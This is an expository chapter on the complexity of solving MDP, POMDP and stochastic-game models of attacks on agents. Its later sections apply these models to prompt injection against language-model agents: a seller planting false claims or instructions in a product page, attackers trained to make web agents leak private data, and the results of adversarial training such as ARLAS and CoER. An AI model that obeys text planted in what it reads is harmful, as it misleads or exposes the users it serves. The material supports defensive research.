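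### Adding an opponent who sees the state

A framework that adds an opponent can take less computation to solve than one that hides the state. In a zero-sum stochastic game, each sweep of Littman's procedure multiplies the error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, 66 sweeps are enough to make the error 1,000 times smaller, while with $\gamma=0.999$ it can take about 6,900. For any fixed discount factor, approximating the game's value therefore takes polynomial time.

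This argument fails if the discount factor is part of the input. Writing 0.999999 takes only five more digits than 0.9, but the procedure needs about 100,000 times as many sweeps. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for this case, even if the players take turns. The turn-based problem is in both NP and coNP, so every "yes" and every "no" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves the turn-based problem in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm also approximates the value when both players move at once.

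Simultaneous moves make exact values awkward. Suppose a robot and an attacker each pick left or right. If they differ, the robot earns 1 and the game ends. If both pick right, it earns nothing and the game ends. If both pick left, they play again, with $\gamma=0.9$. The robot's value satisfies $V=1/(2-0.9V)$, so

$$V=\frac{1-\sqrt{0.1}}{0.9}\approx0.760.$$

Solving larger games exactly can require comparing sums of many square roots, and nobody knows whether that problem is in NP. Approximation is easier. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) shows that approximation is in TFNP for games that score the long-run average reward or the chance of reaching a target. TFNP is the class of search problems that always have an answer and whose answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

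An attacker with its own goal, such as the thief in the earlier example, makes the game general-sum. Finding an approximate equilibrium in stationary policies is then PPAD-complete, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. In a typical PPAD problem, the task is to find another end of a path in a huge network, given one end. Another end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially long. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that the equilibrium problem remains PPAD-hard even when there are only two players, they take turns, and the discount factor and margin of error are fixed.

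The problem remains hard even if the players can coordinate through a shared random signal. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that this is true even when only one player controls the transitions. Daskalakis and colleagues find signal-based equilibria in polynomial time if policies may also depend on the step number, but a victim and an attacker are unlikely to share a signal.

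The table collects these results, along with others from Garrido-Merchán and, in the last row, from Latha and colleagues.

| Framework | Conditions | Cost of solving it |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | finite horizon or discounted | P-complete |
| POMDP | finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP | infinite horizon | undecidable; approximable if discounted |
| Dec-POMDP | fewer steps than states | NEXP-complete |
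| Dec-POMDP | infinite horizon | undecidable |
| Turn-based stochastic game, zero-sum | fixed discount factor | polynomial |
| Turn-based stochastic game, zero-sum | discount factor in the input | NP and coNP; quasipolynomial |
| Simultaneous stochastic game, zero-sum | fixed discount factor, approximate value | polynomial |
| Simultaneous stochastic game, zero-sum | discounted, exact value | in PSPACE; at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots |
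| Stochastic game, general-sum | discounted, stationary equilibrium | PPAD-hard, even approximately |
| POSG, two players, zero-sum | finite horizon | polynomial in the game tree, which can grow exponentially with the horizon |
| One-sided POSG | no time limit, chance of reaching a target | undecidable |

In the setting of the last row, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether a victim can reach its target with probability 1, but no algorithm can always decide whether the victim can get arbitrarily close to probability 1. Getting arbitrarily close was the best the robot could do when the attacker confused cells 2 and 3. If both sides see the state, both questions can be answered in linear time.

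### Why defence is harder than attack

Solving the meta-MDP gives the best attack on a fixed, memoryless victim in polynomial time. But McMahan and colleagues show that finding a near-optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations, even when both sides are memoryless.

Finding a near-optimal defence is hard because even a fixed attack leaves the victim with a POMDP. Any POMDP in which each state produces one fixed observation can be written as an attack problem where the attacker may report only that observation in each state. The attacker then has no choices to make, but the victim still has to solve the POMDP. A fast method for finding near-optimal defences would therefore also find near-optimal policies for all such POMDPs, which Lusena and colleagues show is impossible unless P equals NP. For victims with memory, they show it is impossible unless P equals PSPACE,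 so "NP-hard" may understate the difficulty.

Even memoryless policies are hard to find, because finding one can require solving a logic puzzle. Suppose each observation names a yes-or-no variable, each action gives that variable a value, and the hidden state records which condition is being tested, such as "x or not y". The agent earns a reward if its values meet the condition. Since it can't see which condition applies, it needs one set of values that meets all of them, and finding such a set is a standard NP-hard problem. Similarly, a victim needs one action that suits every state an attacker can disguise as the same observation. Lusena and colleagues prove that planning without any observations is also NP-hard to approximate, so the victim can't avoid the difficulty by ignoring what it observes.

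Checking a defence is much easier than finding one. For a given memoryless policy, solving the meta-MDP takes polynomial time and gives the value that the policy guarantees.

A defence can also be computed in polynomial time if the victim sees the true state and the attacker can't falsify it. McMahan and colleagues further require that the attacker only wants to minimise the victim's reward, and that either there are finitely many possible rewards or the attacker can't alter rewards. The discount factor must be fixed too, because the known polynomial-time results for turn-based games require it. Learning such a defence need not take many more samples than learning in an MDP. *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity* gives an algorithm for turn-based games that needs about $(1-\gamma)^{-3}\epsilon^{-2}$ samples for each state and action to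 come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this matches the best possible for MDPs.

For runs with a fixed number of steps, McMahan and colleagues also allow attackers with other goals. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, choosing the victim's best action given the attacker's reply.

However, this method can miss the best commitment because it ignores threats. Suppose a thief can divert a delivery robot into an alley. If the thief leaves the robot alone, the robot earns 2 and the thief earns 0. In the alley, the robot can hand over its parcel, which gives each of them 1, or set off an alarm, which gives the robot 0 and the thief −1. The method works backwards from the alley, where the robot does better by handing over the parcel, so the thief diverts it and the robot earns 1. If the robot could commit to setting off the alarm, the thief would leave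 it alone and the robot would earn 2. The problem doesn't arise when the rewards are exactly opposed.

### How far an exact solver gets

Kaplowitz and colleagues tested their exact solver for false observations on randomly generated games with four actions. The times for depths 4 to 8 are averages over five games:

| Depth | States | Time in seconds | Searches through the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
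| 4 | 743 | 0.08 | 28 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 | 257 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 | 2,564 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | about 2,200 | 18,000 |

Kaplowitz and colleagues estimate that two more steps multiply the solving time by 20 to 30. In the table, the factor rises from about 18 to 35 and then 42. If it stayed near 40, depth 12 would take a day and depth 14 about 40 days. Memory would probably run out sooner, because depth 10 used 8.6 GB and the number of states grows sixteenfold with every two steps.

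But their twelve-decision version of Freeway took only 2.07 seconds to solve. They merged states that behave identically, which left 5,242 distinct information situations, compared with 87,375 in the random games of depth 8. The number of different histories that matter is therefore a better guide to solving time than the number of steps.

### What approximations give up

Larger problems require approximations, and each gives up a different guarantee:

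| Approximation | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Considering only memoryless defences | the benefit of memory: 0.413 instead of 0.666 for the robot with the confused sensor |
| Planning only a fixed number of steps ahead | exactness: with $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 after ten steps is still worth up to 0.35 |
| Acting as if the most likely state were the true one | any general limit on the loss |
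| Training victim and attacker in turn | convergence, since the policies may cycle |
| Learning from self-play with neural networks and averaging the policies | an exact equilibrium, since the networks' errors remain |
| Combining separate action values for a team, as QMIX does | the best joint policy, if the team's values don't combine in the assumed way |

Averaging matters in self-play because the latest policy may keep circling the equilibrium even when the average policy over time approaches it. Garrido-Merchán therefore considers it a mistake to report only the final policy in zero-sum games with a unique random equilibrium.

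Lusena and colleagues stress that existing methods may still be both fast and nearly optimal on many problems. The hardness results only rule out a guarantee that a fast method will be nearly optimal on every problem.

### When a smaller framework is enough

Some simpler frameworks still give exact solutions. If the attacker follows a known, fixed rule and acts only on the environment, an MDP gives the victim's exact best response. If the victim sees the true state and the attacker can't falsify what it sees, a turn-based game gives the same value as the full POSG.

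Other simplifications change the value, and it matters whether they raise or lower it. The victim's guaranteed value is $\max_\pi\min_\nu V(\pi,\nu)$. Giving the attacker more options or the victim fewer can only lower it. A defence computed under either assumption earns at least the calculated value against the real attacker. The drawback is excess caution, as with the robust MDP for the limited supply of grease, and if the assumed attacker is strong enough, the guarantee may be too low to be useful.

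Weakening the attacker or giving the victim extra information has the opposite effect. For example, a stochastic game overestimates the value under false readings because the robot sees the true state. Making both sides memoryless can cause an error in either direction, as happened in Freeway and the small game with three reported states.

A smaller framework can also understate the threat when the aim is only to test a finished defence. If the attacker's MDP leaves out the defender's memory, as it did for the cautious defender on the 5×5 grid, the defence looks stronger than it is.

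## Do the frameworks fit attacks on language-model agents?

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models. In the simplest case, the model writes one answer and receives one score, which hardly requires a framework with states and transitions. But many language models now work as agents that open web pages and files, call other programs ("tools"), read the results and exchange messages with other agents. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, uses MDPs and POMDPs to distinguish training such agents from training models to write single answers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that an MDP is not enough when several agents interact, and that a stochastic game is the right model.

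A prompt injection attack places hostile text in what a language model reads. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) calls the attack direct if the user types the text, and indirect if the text arrives in a web page, document or tool result that someone else wrote. Indirect injection is harder to model because it involves a third party besides the user and the agent.

### A planted product description

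*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a shopping agent as a POMDP. The agent observes the current web page and the user's request, and its actions are searches and clicks.

Suppose the user wants a two-litre kettle. The shop sells two kettles, and each is equally likely to be the one that holds two litres. Only the second kettle's page mentions capacity, and its seller wrote that page.

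| Part of the model | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | which kettle holds two litres |
| Agent's observation | the request and the text of the pages |
| Agent's reward | 1 for buying the two-litre kettle |
| Attacker | the second kettle's seller |
| Attacker's action | writing the description |
| Attacker's reward | 1 if the agent buys the second kettle |

A POMDP is enough if the seller's rule for writing descriptions never changes, because the rule is then part of the observation probabilities. If the seller adapts the description to the agent's habits, the model has to be a POSG. The game is not zero-sum, because both sides earn 1 when the agent buys the second kettle and that kettle actually holds two litres.

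An honest description would let the agent choose correctly every time. But the seller wants a sale either way, so it always claims two litres. The agent learns nothing from this claim and can be right only half the time, much as the robot learned nothing from a sensor that always reported "cell 3".

The description resembles a falsified observation if the state contains only the facts about the kettles. If the state also includes the page, the agent reads the page correctly, and the description is a hostile message from a player who is allowed to write it. The value of the game is the same whichever way the state is defined. *LivePI* (2026) doesn't distinguish between falsified observations and hostile messages. Its list of untrusted sources includes web pages, files and group-chat messages, which all end up in the same text that the agent reads before it acts.

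The seller could also address an instruction to the agent. The instruction contains no information about the kettles, so an optimal agent would lose nothing by reading it. A real language model might obey it, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Unlike the false claim, which harms even an optimal agent, the instruction works only when the model's policy is not optimal. A POSG can represent both attacks, but the value of the game reflects only the harm from the false claim.

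### Why no small set bounds the text

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies the SA-MDP and its allowed set $B(s)$ to conversations. The attacker may change up to five characters in each message, and the paper computes a lower bound on the probability that the conversation stays safe. Multiplying the bounds for single turns soon gives a weak guarantee, since 0.95 per turn becomes 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty. They derive better bounds under extra assumptions about how conversations develop, although their experiments estimate the required quantities by sampling.

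They state that the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that work through meaning. The number of changed characters is a poor measure of such attacks, because the one-character change from "1 litre" to "2 litre" reverses the agent's choice, while rewording an honest description may change a hundred characters without affecting that choice.

A modeller could instead allow any text up to some length. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{1280}$ possible texts of 256 tokens. The set is still finite, so a POSG can represent the attacker and the existence results for finite games still apply. But nobody could list all the attacker's actions, let alone solve the game exactly.

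Researchers therefore mostly limit where the attacker can write. Wallace and colleagues let it edit one tool result or a few unprivileged files. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) allows one injection per run, with at most 256 tokens for the attacker's request. In Standen and colleagues' terms, these models limit an attack's scope more than its size.

### Attacker and agent as players

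*Learning to Inject* (2026) models writing an injection against a fixed agent as an MDP in which the attacker adds one token at a time.

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train both the attacker and the agent, using a method called ARLAS. At each step, the attacker adds text to a web page, and the agent then chooses a tool call. The attacker succeeds if the agent leaks the user's private data, which the attacker can't see. They call this a two-player zero-sum Markov game. In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same term for a setting where the agent reads both a screenshot and the text of a page, and one injection corrupts both.

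The definition in ARLAS gives the agent the page, the user's data and the injection as three separate entries, but in the experiment the program inserts the injection into the page. An agent that saw the entries separately could discard the injection, just as the robot could ignore a false reading in a stochastic game where it also saw the true state. In the experiment, the agent has to work out which text to distrust. Its observation should therefore be the combined page, which makes the model a POSG.

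Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, define a partially observable, general-sum game directly. The attacker can inject text several times in one run, once at each permitted place. It sees the agent's public actions but not its private instructions or reasoning. The state records the condition of the tools, both sides' histories, the places already used, whose turn it is and how many steps remain. The table compares the final rewards, assuming that CoER's attacker submits text in a valid format:

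| Outcome | ARLAS: attacker, agent | CoER: attacker, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Attack fails, agent completes the task | −1, 1 | 0.05, 1 |
| Attack fails, agent doesn't complete the task | −1, −1 | 0.05, −0.2 |

Neither game is zero-sum. In ARLAS, the rewards add up to −2 when the agent fails its task without the attack succeeding. Training therefore doesn't reward the attacker for merely disrupting the agent, so an agent that resists this attacker may still be easy to disrupt.

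Attackers are also more dangerous when they can react during a run. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues kept both models fixed and found that letting the attacker see the agent's actions and its own earlier attempts raised its success rate from 29.6% to 38.8%. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) similarly argues that when a user tries to overcome a chatbot's safeguards over several turns, a reply that seems safe now can help the attacker later, so the defender has to plan several turns ahead.

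### What training against an attacker achieved

Training the attacker and the defender in turn can produce the same cycle as in the crossed-wires example. *MAGIC* (2026), a method for making chatbots safer, trains this way, freezing one side while it updates the other. ARLAS trains the agent against all earlier versions of the attacker so that it doesn't forget old defences. The defender can also become too strong for the attacker to learn from, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives the attacker extra training first.

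The gains from ARLAS were small on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that the agents had not trained on. For one model, the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% and the share of completed tasks rose from 24.4% to 25.8%. When that model trained without the earlier attackers, the attack success rate was 6.6%, no better than before training.

CoER had a much larger effect. Across 1,187 test cases, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. The game alone reduced attack success only to 25.8%. The rest came from a final stage in which the agent imitated stronger models that had completed tasks safely under attack. A separate experiment varied both the agent's starting point and the attacks that the stronger models faced:

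| Agent before the final stage | Stronger models faced fixed attacks | Stronger models faced trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Model trained in the game | 9.0% | 0.25% |

The game thus improved the agent and produced attackers that made the demonstrations more useful. But the 0.2% depends on the attacker. When earlier attackers had eight attempts at each case, at least one succeeded in 5.0% of cases. On AgentLAB, an outside test with a different attacking model, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time, down from 37.4% against the original model. CoER's attacker and defender started from the same model, so they may share blind spots.

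Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained their attacker with about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting one, so it effectively moves second, like the follower in a Stackelberg game. When trained against a single defender, it often settled on a few kinds of attack, so the researchers trained it against many defenders at once. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, OpenAI's latest model at the time. Fewer than 4% of attacks on the model succeeded in a test on unfamiliar scenarios. In harder tests, on attacks and tasks held back from training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The researchers consider the problem "far from solved".

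Hashmi and colleagues study an attacker whose only goal is to make the task fail. Their agent fills in web forms, and another model predicts how each page will change. To avoid rewarding the attacker for the agent's own mistakes, they replay a successful run with the injection added and reward the attacker only if the run now fails.

| Situation | Tasks completed before training | After training |
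|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Attackers from the training | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| A stronger model that took no part in the training | 23.0% | 30.7% |

Even after training, the agent failed more than two thirds of the tasks under the strongest attack. Some of these tasks may have been impossible, because the simulated page could lose a button that the task required, and nobody checked for this. CoER's 0.2% counts only runs in which the attacker achieved a specific goal, so it is not comparable with these failure rates.

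### Instructions and data in one channel

None of the frameworks distinguishes an instruction from a fact, because both are observations. One remedy is to include each text's source in the observation. In the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues use, every input has a level of authority, and the model learns to follow the developer or user over a tool result. This can stop the agent from following a seller's instruction, but it doesn't help the agent determine whether the kettle holds two litres. The remedy also depends on the agent respecting the labels. Hashmi and colleagues note that attackers have bypassed StruQ, a defence that trains a model to separate instructions from data with reserved markers.

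The robot with the confused sensor could ignore its readings and follow a fixed plan. Hashmi and colleagues point out that a web agent can't ignore the page, because it contains the values and buttons the agent needs. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter that discards suspicious text. The filter stopped all of a set of fixed attacks on one model, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

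### What should the agent's reward be?

A user's request rarely specifies a complete reward function. The more the user leaves open, the harder it is for the agent to tell whether an instruction on a page serves the user. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended model succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent, and 13.9% when the request was fully specified. The groups were small, but most of the other results showed the same pattern.

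The choice of reward also determines what an equilibrium guarantees. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one chatbot to play both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's response to every prompt is safe, as judged by the model that scores it. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0 and an unsafe response scores less. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least 0. An unsafe response to any prompt would contradict this, because the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the score below 0.

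This argument gives a much weaker guarantee when the agent has a task to complete. In ARLAS, an agent that does nothing earns −1, the same as one that leaks the user's data. In CoER, an agent that does nothing earns −0.2. If attacks succeed with probability $q$, CoER's agent earns at most $(1-q)-q=1-2q$ on average. At equilibrium it must earn at least the −0.2 it would get by doing nothing, which only rules out attack success rates above 60%. The success rate measured in CoER's experiments is much lower, but the game doesn't guarantee it.

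Zhang, Xiao and colleagues avoid some of the ambiguity by using programs to check what the agent did and whether it completed the task. This works when the task has a definite result. For tasks that are harder to score, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the attacker and defender separate rewards, based on comparisons between pairs of responses. This may make it harder for a model to exploit scoring errors.

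### Who is in the game?

Each framework has a fixed set of agents, but an agent on the web reads pages by unknown authors and may start other agents during a task. A modeller can handle this by setting a maximum number of players, recording in the state who is present, and giving absent players a dummy move. If the agent doesn't know which authors are hostile, the modeller can represent their intentions as hidden types, as Li and colleagues do for teams with a possible traitor.

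It is simpler to treat all the hostile authors as one attacker who can write in every untrusted place. If they share a goal, this errs on the side of caution.

Merging the defenders into one is riskier because it can make the system look safer than it is. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), an adversary questions several language-model agents and combines their answers to infer something private. Each agent may see only the questions it receives, but a single defender who saw all of them could notice a pattern that no agent could see alone.
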